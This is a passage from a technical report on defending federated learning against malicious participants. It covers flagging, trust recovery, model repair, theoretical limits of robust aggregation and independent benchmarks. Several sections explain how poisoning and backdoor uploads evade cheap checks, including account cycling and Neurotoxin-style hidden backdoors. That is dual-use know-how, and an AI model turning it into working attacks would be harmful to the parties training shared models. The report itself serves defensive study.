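| Little Is Enough | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
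| Swapped labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled to 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 28.7% | 74.5% |

The safeguard caught every attacker in the first two rows and none in the next two, where their uploads did no measurable harm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last attack to stay just inside the limits. It also escaped detection, but lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, accuracy under this attack was 60 per cent, against 66 to 69 per cent under the other four. These results show that a defence can work without identifying everyone who misbehaves.

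Allen-Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with suitable limits, the safeguard is very unlikely to remove an honest participant. But they assume that all honest gradients average to the same true gradient, which is false for non-IID data. A hospital whose uploads always lean 0.3 units towards a rare disease would accumulate the same 30 units as the attacker, and the coordinator would remove it permanently. In their experiments, they also needed a trial run on a participant known to be honest to choose the limits.

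### Comparing a participant with its own past

Comparing participants with their own earlier uploads could treat unusual data more fairly. In *FLDetector* (2022), Zhang, Cao and colleagues have the coordinator predict each upload from the participant's previous one:

predicted Δₖ,ₜ = Δₖ,ₜ₋₁ + H(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

H is an estimate of how gradients change as the parameters move. The coordinator averages the gap between each participant's predicted and actual uploads over ten rounds, and treats participants with persistently large gaps as malicious. Suppose a hospital uploaded (1.0, 0.7) last round and the model's movement should change the upload by (−0.1, −0.1). If the hospital now sends (0.9, 0.65), its upload is only 0.05 from the predicted (0.9, 0.6), even if other hospitals' uploads are very different.

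This works less well on non-IID data than the example suggests. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector failed to identify malicious participants accurately in many tests and attributes this to differences in participants' data. One likely reason is that FLDetector uses the same H for everyone, so its predictions are most accurate for typical participants. An attacker who trains normally on mislabelled data may also be consistent from round to round, since the false labels don't change.

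Guo and colleagues describe two ways to learn a participant's reliability during training. One uses a hidden Markov model, which treats reliability as a hidden state that can change over time and estimates it from the uploads. The basic idea is to update, after every round, the probability that a participant is malicious. In the example with 100 participants, each starts with a 5 per cent chance of being malicious. One flag raises this to 49 per cent, a second to 94 and a third to 99.7. If the round after the first flag is clean, the probability drops to 9 per cent. A hidden Markov model also allows for an honest participant turning malicious, for example after someone breaks into its computer.

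The other method, Justinian's GAAvernor, uses reinforcement learning. A program gives participants credit and learns by trial and error whom to trust. Its reward is the drop in loss on a clean dataset after the update. Like other tests on trusted data, it may misjudge participants whose data differ from the clean dataset. Guo and colleagues classify both methods as designed for IID data.

A participant's gradient history can also help distinguish malice from unreliability. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) uses a long and a short record of each participant's gradients for this purpose, and reports that the method works with up to 47.5 per cent of participants malicious and 10 per cent unreliable. The distinction matters because a participant with faulty equipment needs a warning and a chance to fix it.

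### Letting trust recover

Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a method called FL-LTD that never excludes anyone. Each participant reports its training loss ℓ along with its upload, and the coordinator computes the relative change since the previous round:

change = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / (ℓₜ₋₁ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A very large change triggers a flag because it may indicate poisoning. So does a very small change while the loss is still high, because the participant may not be training at all. After a flag, the coordinator sets a counter to M and reduces the participant's weight. The counter drops by one after each normal round, and at zero the participant gets its full weight back. With five participants and a reduced weight of 0.1, a suspect's share of the average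 falls from 20 per cent to 2.4.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on non-IID MNIST digits for 20 rounds with five participants, one of which reported false losses. Accuracy was 84 per cent with FL-LTD and 41 per cent with plain averaging. This is weak evidence, because they compare the method with no other defence and give no false-alarm rate. It's also unclear why the attack hurt plain averaging, which ignores the reported losses, though the attacker presumably changed its upload as well.

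The method's main weakness is that it relies on the loss the suspect reports. An attacker can report a smoothly falling loss while uploading any gradient. A malicious upload that damages the shared model may also cause honest participants to be flagged together, because their losses will jump in the next round. Restoring trust gradually is still useful, and a coordinator could combine it with a test that is harder for participants to falsify.

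### What each response costs when it is wrong

How sure the coordinator needs to be depends on the response:

| Response | Cost to an honest participant | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Its data count for less | Influence the model slightly |
| Delayed upload | Its work is out of date when used | Do the same harm later |
| Temporary exclusion | The model misses its data for some rounds | Return when the exclusion ends |
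| Permanent exclusion | The model loses its data for good | Return under a new account |
| Human review | It waits and may have to explain its data | Mislead the reviewer |

Let p be the probability that a suspect is malicious, H the harm from doing nothing if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

If dropping an honest upload does a tenth as much harm as accepting a malicious one, the threshold for dropping is 9 per cent, and a single flag is enough. Wrongly expelling someone might do 50 times as much harm as letting an attacker stay, if the coordinator keeps dropping most of the attacker's uploads. The threshold for expulsion is then 98 per cent, so the coordinator needs three flags in a row in the example, and more if errors aren't independent.

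Lowering a participant's weight is the easiest response to reverse, but it only works together with a length limit.

A delay makes sense if the coordinator uses the time to collect more evidence, for example by testing the upload on more data. The delay may do little harm to an honest participant. In the safeguard tests, four of the ten participants sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old, the coordinator included them all, and accuracy was within half a point of normal. Slowing the suspect's connection, as Li and colleagues do in the early stages of their graduated response, brings no new evidence about the upload.

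If a suspect is honest, excluding it temporarily loses far fewer of its contributions than expelling it. In a run of 1,000 rounds, a 20-round exclusion loses 2 per cent of its possible contributions, while expulsion after round 50 loses 95 per cent. Temporary exclusion also gives a participant with a software fault time to fix it.

Human review becomes practical if reviewers see only participants who are flagged repeatedly. In the example, the coordinator raises about 46 flags in five rounds, but flags only about five participants three or more times. Unlike a statistical test, a reviewer could ask these participants about their equipment, software and kinds of data.

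### Appeals, re-entry and new accounts

None of these methods gives participants a way to appeal. A fair appeal is hard to design because the best evidence of a suspect's innocence is usually its private data. The coordinator could ask the suspect to train on a public dataset, then compare the result with its own result on the same data. This would reveal faulty software but wouldn't show whether the suspect's private labels are correct. To check the labels, the coordinator could have other participants with similar data test the upload, as in the peer-testing scheme of Zhao, Hu and colleagues. If no participants have similar data, an appeal may require an audit by someone allowed to see the suspect's records.

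Re-entry can also be automatic. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a version of their safeguard that readmits everyone at regular intervals, which is every six passes through the training data when it uses both windows. This restores participants whose equipment failed temporarily. Accuracy stayed high even under the Little Is Enough attack, because the coordinator caught the attackers again after each reset. Readmission is reasonable when the coordinator can detect a repeat offender before it does much damage. It's riskier with backdoors, which may need only a few successful rounds.

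These penalties work only if participants keep the same identity. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out, Krum and the median only require that malicious participants be few enough in each round, so in theory attackers can change accounts freely. A method that uses history fails if they do. Under the three-flag rule, an attacker can send two malicious uploads, abandon the account and start again with a clean record, without ever reaching the threshold. If new accounts are free, even an expelled attacker loses almost nothing. The penalties mostly harm honest participants who value their reputation and so can't simply switch accounts.

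In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) note that coordinators can look for Sybil identities using IP addresses, network behaviour and social connections. These clues may expose a careless attacker, but a determined one can rent machines in different places, and honest participants in the same hospital or university may share an IP address.

The alternative is to make an identity harder to replace. A group of hospitals can require a contract, and an open group can require a deposit. An open group can also give newcomers little weight until they have a good record, and open training runs use score penalties in a similar way. If a participant needs 50 good rounds to earn full weight, an attacker who loses an account after two attacks has to do 50 rounds of useful work before the next two at full weight. But honest newcomers have to wait just as long, and an attacker with many accounts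 can build their records at the same time.

### Repairing the model after an expulsion

Expelling an attacker doesn't undo what it has already done to the model. Detection often takes many rounds, and some attacks are discovered only after training has finished. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* describes a method for that case, which identifies the attackers once someone finds an input that the model misclassifies. In its tests, the method did this with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. But when it used only the misclassified input as evidence, it wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of honest participants on CIFAR-10.

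The simplest repair is to roll back to an earlier copy of the model. If an attacker began in round 50 and the coordinator expels it in round 400, going back to round 49 removes the damage but discards 350 rounds of honest work. As Cao and colleagues note, the coordinator usually doesn't know when the attack began. It could go back to just before the attacker joined, but if the attacker was there from the start, it would have to retrain from scratch. FLDetector also restarts training after removing the participants it detects.

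FedRecover makes retraining cheaper for participants. During the original training, the coordinator stores the model and every upload from every round. After expelling the attackers, it starts again from the initial model and estimates what the remaining participants would have sent:

estimated upload = old upload + H(new parameters − old parameters)

The formula resembles FLDetector's, but FedRecover uses a separate H for each participant. Suppose a model has one parameter x and a participant's gradient is x − 5, so H is 1. In the poisoned run, x was 2 and the participant sent −3. In the repaired run, x has reached 4, so the correct gradient is −1. Reusing the old upload would give the wrong step, but adding H × (4 − 2) to it gives −3 + 2 = −1. When Cao and colleagues replayed the old honest uploads without this correction, the recovered models were nearly as bad as guessing.

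In a neural network, H is only an approximation, and the errors build up. The coordinator therefore requests real uploads from participants in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests one whenever an estimate contains an abnormally large value. Over 2,000 rounds, the regular requests total about 220, so participants avoid 89 per cent of the retraining work.

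In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1 per cent with a 7 per cent error rate on ordinary digits, the same as full retraining, and saved participants 88 per cent of the work. It also matched retraining when the coordinator had missed some attackers or expelled honest participants, except when at least 40 per cent of attackers remained and the coordinator used plain averaging.

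The coordinator takes on much of the burden instead. Cao and colleagues estimate that one million participants who each join 100 rounds would require about 100 terabytes of storage, even for a small network whose uploads are about a megabyte each. *FedUP* (2025) raises a privacy objection, because anyone who obtains the stored uploads can try to reconstruct training data from them. FedRecover also needs individual uploads, so it can't be combined with secure aggregation.

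The savings for participants don't necessarily make recovery faster. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, compared several methods on MNIST after an attack by 6 of 20 participants:

| Method | Accuracy after the Trim attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 406 seconds |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 seconds |
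| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 seconds |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 seconds |
| FAUN (their method) | 96.3% | 124 seconds |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining, probably because the coordinator had to estimate so many uploads. Participants in this test also trained for five local epochs per round, so their uploads were pseudo-gradients, which FedRecover's formula doesn't describe as well. FedRecover may still be the better choice when participants are phones with limited batteries and the coordinator has a data centre.

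FAUN stores only the last ten rounds of the attackers' uploads. The coordinator averages them, uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby direction that does more harm, and tries to remove that direction from the model while the honest participants continue training. This took 50 rounds, compared with 200 for the other methods, and reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.8 to 0.5 per cent.

Those numbers are promising, but the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of just continuing to train with the honest participants for 50 rounds. The printed update formula also has the same sign as ordinary training, so it would repeat the malicious step instead of reversing it. This may be a misprint, but anyone using the method should check it first.

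## Which harmful uploads do cheap checks miss, and why?

A coordinator can expel an attacker or repair the damage only if it detects a problem. Any check that allows for differences between honest participants also lets through malicious changes of about the same size. Researchers in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, have worked out how much harm such changes can do. A better rule can prevent some of this harm, but no rule based only on participants' uploads can prevent all of it.

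### How a small bias adds up

Suppose 100 participants each upload a million values, and each honest value varies randomly around the correct one with a standard deviation of 1. An honest upload is then about √1,000,000 = 1,000 away from the correct vector. Ten participants are malicious, and they add 0.5 to every value on top of the same random variation. This shift has a length of 500, half that of the noise in an honest upload.

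Since ten of the 100 uploads contain the shift, it moves the average by 50 per round. Chance alone moves the average by about 1,000/√100 = 100, so the shift is hard to see in a single round. But random errors partly cancel over time, and the shift does not:

| Rounds | Total bias | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

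After four rounds, the bias dominates. The calculation assumes that honest errors are independent across participants and rounds, that the attackers always push in the same direction, and that the coordinator averages everything that passes its check. It also leaves out how the model responds to being pushed. In real training, honest gradients pull the model back once it is off course, so it would probably settle at a wrong point instead of drifting forever.

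A strict enough distance check would catch these ten uploads. They are about √(1,000² + 500²) = 1,118 from the correct vector, while honest uploads in this idealised example are all within a few units of 1,000 from it. But real participants have different data and batch sizes, so the lengths of their uploads can easily differ by more than 12 per cent, and the coordinator has to set a threshold loose enough to allow for that variation.

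*All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) considers a simple strategy of removing every point longer than 2√p, where p is the number of values in each point, and averaging the rest. With a million values the limit is 2,000, so all ten uploads would pass, and ten uploads at the limit could move the average by 200. The strategy can work when there are few values but fails when there are many. With the best possible method, the part of the error that comes from corruption doesn't grow with p.

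The attackers are harder to detect individually than as a group. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that outliers at ordinary distances can move the average far only if many of them deviate in roughly the same direction. If the ten shifts pointed in random directions, they would move the average by about 16 instead of 50. After the coordinator subtracts the correct vector from each upload, two shifted uploads in the example have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with near zero for two honest ones.

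A coordinator can look for directions in which the uploads vary suspiciously. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes methods of estimating an average that tolerate a fixed share of corrupted points regardless of the number of dimensions. These methods require a lot of computation for large networks and depend on assumptions about honest data. Hospitals with similar patients will also upload gradients that point in similar directions, so agreement alone doesn't prove an attack.

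### Remembering who sent what

Some bias gets through because the coordinator treats each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share of participants, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all belong to this class. More rounds don't remove the error, even if all participants draw their data from the same pool.

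The proof compares two situations. In the first, everyone is honest, but a few participants in each round happen to draw unusual examples and send unusual gradients. The coordinator should count these gradients, because they are part of the true average. In the second, a fixed group of attackers sends the same unusual gradients, and the coordinator should ignore them. If the coordinator doesn't track who sent each gradient, the uploads look the same in both situations, so it must produce the same model, which is wrong in at least one of them. A coordinator that tracks senders across rounds can tell the difference, because honest outliers come from different participants each time.

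Checks that use memory of earlier rounds only work if attackers keep their identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different participants can be malicious in each round, the same error applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance.

Participants can build the memory into their uploads by using momentum. Instead of the latest gradient gₜ, each participant sends a running average:

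mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. In the earlier example, honest noise falls from 1,000 to about 230, so the coordinator can tighten its threshold in proportion. A shift of half a standard deviation then has a length of only 115 and moves the average by 11.5 per round. Bias takes about 76 rounds to overtake the noise instead of four, and about 800 with β = 0.99.

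Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and found that it generally improved every rule they tried. One drawback is that the older gradients in the average come from earlier versions of the model. Their proof therefore combines high momentum with small training steps, so that the model doesn't change much while the average builds up.

### Disagreement that no rule can resolve

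Momentum doesn't help with differences between participants' data, because these persist from round to round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that some error is unavoidable when the data differ in this way. The proof again uses two situations that look identical to the coordinator, this time even if it tracks who sent each upload.

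Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter, x. Nine have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The tenth has the loss x²/2 − 10x, which is lowest at x = 10. If the tenth hospital is honest and treats unusual patients, the coordinator should minimise the average loss of all ten, which is lowest at x = 1. If it is malicious and has invented its data, the coordinator should minimise the average loss of the other nine, which is lowest at x = 0. It receives the same uploads either way, so it has to choose x without knowing which case it is in:

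| Choice of x | Excess loss if the tenth hospital is honest | Excess loss if it is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median's answer) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (the average's answer) | 0 | 0.5 |

No choice gets both numbers below 0.125. In general, the unavoidable error is of the order of δζ²/μ, where δ is the malicious share and ζ² is a limit on the average squared gap between each honest participant's gradient and the honest average. This error grows with the malicious share and with how much honest participants disagree. In the example, δ = 0.1, ζ² = 10 and μ = 1, so δζ²/μ is 1, and the unavoidable error is an eighth of that.

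The proof covers every rule because it doesn't depend on what the coordinator does with the uploads. A malicious hospital that behaves consistently sends exactly what an honest one with unusual patients would send, so more rounds or more computing power can't distinguish the two. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same approach, with two problems on which a robust rule returns identical results.

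Answering the question requires outside information, such as an inspection of the hospital's records or trusted data that include similar patients. Karimireddy and colleagues note that methods exist for overcoming differences in data when the server has the entire training dataset, as in volunteer computing. The server can have the entire dataset in an open run that trains on public text, but not in a collaboration between hospitals.

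The bound can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that honest disagreement has a fixed limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this can fail even in least-squares regression, the standard method of fitting a line. In their example, one participant's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as θ does. They therefore allow the average squared gap to be as large as

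G² + B²‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the average honest gradient, G covers the disagreement that remains when that gradient is zero, and B measures how much disagreement grows with it. In the least-squares example, G is 0 and B is 1.

With f malicious participants out of n, Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a useful result for all problems of this kind unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that limit, the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than

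(G²/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The second factor rises steeply near the limit:

| B | Limit on malicious share | Factor at 5% malicious | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.11 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

An honest majority may therefore not be enough. The table shows worst cases, so a particular network may tolerate more attackers, but the coordinator would have to run experiments to find out.

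Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the error caused by noisy gradients from the error caused by differences in participants' data. They study aggregation rules whose result has a squared distance from the honest average of at most κ times the spread of the honest uploads. Without momentum, both errors remain however long training lasts. Momentum removes the error from noise but not the error from different data, which they prove is unavoidable for these methods. If f of the n participants are malicious, κ must be at least f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when 10 per cent are malicious and 2 when 40 per cent are.

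### Bucketing and larger models

Many rules do worse than these limits require because they discard uploads from honest minorities. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing to reduce this loss. The coordinator randomly divides the uploads into buckets of size s, averages each bucket and applies its usual rule to the averages. Averaging makes the variance between honest buckets s times smaller, so an honest participant with unusual data stands out less. Dividing the uploads differently each round also gives that participant's data repeated chances to influence the model.

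The disadvantage of averaging uploads in buckets is that one malicious upload contaminates its whole bucket. If ten of 100 uploads are malicious, buckets of two produce 50 averages, of which up to ten are contaminated, so the malicious share can double from 10 to 20 per cent. Buckets of five produce only 20 averages, and up to ten may again be contaminated, so honest averages may no longer be a majority.

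Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on handwritten digits with non-IID participants. In one test there were 20 participants, no attackers, and far more examples of some digits than of others. In the other, five of 25 participants were malicious and the digits were balanced. These are the accuracies:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with buckets | 20% malicious | 20% malicious, with buckets |
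|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without bucketing or attackers, Krum and both medians learned mainly the two or three most common digits. Bucketing recovered most of the loss for the two medians but less than half for Krum, still a large benefit for such a simple step. Plain averaging did best in the second test because the attack was designed to exploit the weaknesses of robust rules, so this result isn't evidence that averaging is safe. Bucketing also can't bring the error below the unavoidable minimum, because the tenth hospital's upload remains ambiguous in any bucket.

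A larger model can avoid that error in some cases. The ten hospitals disagree because they have to share one parameter. If the model had a separate parameter for unusual patients, it could fit everyone's data, and all honest gradients would shrink towards zero during training. An attacker whose gradients stayed large would then become easier to spot.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the correct result under these conditions if δ is below 1/(60cB²), where c describes the quality of the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1 and B = 1, the guarantee holds only if fewer than about 1.7 per cent of participants are malicious. For centred clipping they had proved only c = 4,000, which makes the guarantee nearly useless in practice, though they hadn't tried to improve that value. The idea is still plausible for large networks, which can often fit all of their training data.

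But a model that can learn about unusual patients without changing its other outputs can probably learn a planted behaviour in the same way.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding backdoors to the secrecy of the trigger, the mark or other feature that activates them. A coordinator that tests ordinary inputs will find one only if the trigger happens to be among them. If a fraction q of inputs contains the trigger, the probability that N random test examples include it at least once is

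1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a trigger occurs in one image in 10,000, a test on 1,000 images has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 images. Even then, the backdoor would cause only a few errors, alongside about 3,000 ordinary ones from a model with 90 per cent accuracy. If the trigger never occurs naturally, no number of ordinary images will reveal the backdoor.

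The coordinator could add possible triggers to its test images, but it would have to guess what they look like. A black-and-white patch of three by three pixels has 346,112 possible combinations of pattern and position in a 28-by-28-pixel image, and real triggers can be larger, fainter or spread across the image.

Mathematical results suggest that no fast check works in every case. Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that deciding whether a neural network matches a given function on every input is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a whole model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For certain simple kinds of network, inspecting all the parameters doesn't help either.

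Under their assumptions, these proofs rule out an efficient test that can certify any model as free of backdoors. They don't show that every backdoor is hard to find, and defenders may still catch many real ones. The first proof concerns the hardest cases, and the second assumes the attacker controls the entire training process, whereas a participant contributes only one upload among many.

Examining an upload can't distinguish a backdoor from a specialist hospital's knowledge of a rare disease, because both change the model's output on a few unusual inputs and leave its other outputs alone. The difference is whether the training labels are correct, and only the hospital can see them.

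Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that standard aggregation rules are very vulnerable to backdoors on MNIST unless the defence uses clean validation data that the server holds. They also note that many defences for network data, such as papers linked by citations, unrealistically assume that clean validation data are available. Clean data can help if planting the backdoor also disturbs ordinary outputs or leaves a recognisable pattern inside the model, but they don't reveal the trigger.

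### Losing the majority, and harm before the first flag

If half the uploads equal a and the other half equal b, a coordinator that only compares uploads can't tell which half is honest. Its error has no limit, since a and b can be any distance apart. Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument to show why rules that only compare uploads fail once attackers are no longer a minority. Trusted data may still let the coordinator choose correctly.

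An honest majority in the whole population doesn't guarantee one in every round, especially when rounds are small. If 30 per cent of a large population is malicious and the coordinator picks ten participants at random, attackers will outnumber honest participants in about 47 of every 1,000 rounds. With 50 participants per round, that falls to about one in 1,000.

Attackers can also do harm before the coordinator has any reason to suspect them. If a check flags each malicious upload with probability p, independently of the others, an average of

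(1 − p)/p

malicious uploads get through before the first flag. That is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, but nine when p is 0.1. If malicious uploads look no more unusual than honest ones, p is just the false-alarm rate. At 5 per cent, 19 uploads get through on average, and the flag that follows tells the coordinator nothing, since an honest participant would have received one just as soon.

A coordinator can reduce this harm by limiting every participant's influence from the first round, without trying to identify attackers. Centred clipping does this by limiting how far each upload may be from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result:

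new result = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

No single upload can move the result more than τ/n away from v. Take the five uploads from the start of the report, with v = (1.0, 0.9) and τ = 0.3. The four honest uploads, including the unusual (1.0, 0.7), are all within 0.3 of v, so they count in full. The malicious upload (−3, −3) is 5.6 away from v, and clipping shortens that distance to 0.3. The result is (0.96, 0.88), close to the honest average of (1.0, 0.925). Limiting the length of the uploads gave only (0.60, 0.54).

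The coordinator has to choose τ without knowing how much honest uploads vary. A τ that is too small shortens the contributions of unusual honest participants, while one that is too large gives attackers more influence. Karimireddy and colleagues set τ by a simple formula that worked well in their experiments, but describe automatic adjustment as an open problem. Momentum also helps because it reduces noise in honest uploads, which allows a smaller τ.

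Clipping also roughly limits how far malicious uploads can move the parameters before the first flag. With 100 participants, 19 malicious uploads can move them by a total of at most 0.19τ. But a small change in the right direction could still affect the model's output on a rare input, so clipping protects much less against backdoors than against general damage.

The main blind spots of each check are:

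| Check | Harm it can reveal | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the upload | Extra classes or the wrong image format | Any harmful values in the right format |
| Length | Extremely large or small uploads | Uploads of ordinary length that point the wrong way |
| Distance from other uploads | Large, isolated deviations | Bias within the range of honest differences; a malicious majority |
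| Similarity between uploads | Several accounts pushing in the same direction | A lone attacker; accounts that agree no more than similar honest participants |
| Direction or loss on trusted data | Reversed gradients and clear losses of general accuracy | Backdoors; damage to cases missing from the trusted data |
| Tests by other participants | Damage to kinds of data that honest testers hold | Backdoors; damage to data that no tester holds |
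| History over many rounds | Steady bias that outgrows random noise | Bias that resembles a lasting difference in data; early harm; attackers who change accounts |
| Number of downloads | Unusually frequent requests for the model | Data theft by a participant who downloads at the normal rate |

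## How well do screening defences hold up in independent tests?

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, on datasets and against attacks they chose. Two studies from 2025 tested defences that other people had designed. One tested 17 defences against the same set of attacks. The other re-tested three defences under harder conditions to find out why the original results had looked so good.

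### Seventeen defences against the same attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Participants sent either single gradients or updates from several passes over their local data, which were either IID or non-IID. These settings give 2,040 combinations. Every participant took part in every round.

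The table shows results for 12 of the methods, averaged over both ways of training and both kinds of data. For the eight attacks that aim at general damage, it gives the accuracy that remained. For the other seven, which aim at targeted changes, mostly backdoors, it gives the attack's success rate, so lower is better. Two of the methods, DnC and FLAME, are new here. DnC finds the direction in which uploads differ most and removes those furthest out along it. FLAME groups uploads by direction, keeps the main group, limits the length of each upload in it to the median and adds noise.

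| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
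| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| AUROR | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1 per cent on MNIST and 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse on MNIST than plain averaging, which has no defence. FLTrust held up best against general damage, but its trusted data followed the same distribution as the participants' data, which is the ideal case for it. Targeted attacks still succeeded against it almost half the time on CIFAR-10. Krum did poorly against general damage but was very good at blocking targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

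Most defences work much worse on non-IID data. With single gradients on MNIST, DnC's accuracy under attack fell from 95.1 per cent on IID data to 66.1 per cent on non-IID data, FLAME's from 94.4 to 55.0 and the median's from 91.9 to 52.3. FLTrust's fell less, from 95.4 to 88.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

In a further test on MNIST with 50 participants, the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24. Accuracy under general attacks fell by about 35 per cent with Krum and 20 per cent with FLAME, but only about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC.

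Results also depend on whether participants upload single gradients or train locally first. With single gradients computed from IID digits, reversing the sign of malicious uploads cut average accuracy to 51.5 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent when participants made several local passes. Backdoors tended to be more successful with local training. Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest participants seldom change, succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time with single gradients and 74.6 per cent with local training. A run that uses pseudo-gradients may therefore be less vulnerable to general sabotage but more vulnerable to targeted changes.

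The benchmark also has weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, random noise cut average accuracy to 50.3 per cent, while the subtler Little Is Enough attack left it at 70.1 per cent, barely below normal. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack's standard formula gave too small a shift for this dataset and needs manual tuning. A real attacker would do that tuning, so the result is weak evidence of how dangerous the attack can be.

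Bucketing had improved Krum in its designers' tests, but it finished last on MNIST with 38.5 per cent. Under the targeted attacks it reached only 48.4 per cent, while Krum without bucketing reached 88.4 per cent. The low scores look more like the result of an unsuitable setting or a bug than of a successful attack.

FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't carry over from the other dataset. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining outlier detection with robust statistics such as the median, and avoiding settings that need tuning for each dataset. They also suggest including Krum and Multi-Krum in tests involving data poisoning, and FLAME in tests involving altered uploads.

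### Six common faults

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring faults in how researchers test them:

| Fault | Share of papers | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | Use tasks of varying difficulty, including language |
| Similar data for everyone | About 50% | Use naturally uneven data or imitate them |
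| Slow training methods | About 40% | Use methods that converge quickly |
| No test at the scale of phones | 76% | Include very large groups |
| Naive attacks | About 40% | Design attacks against the specific defence |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Report results per participant and per class |

Researchers re-tested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover on four image collections and a language task, using networks suited to each. In most tests, 20 per cent of participants were malicious.

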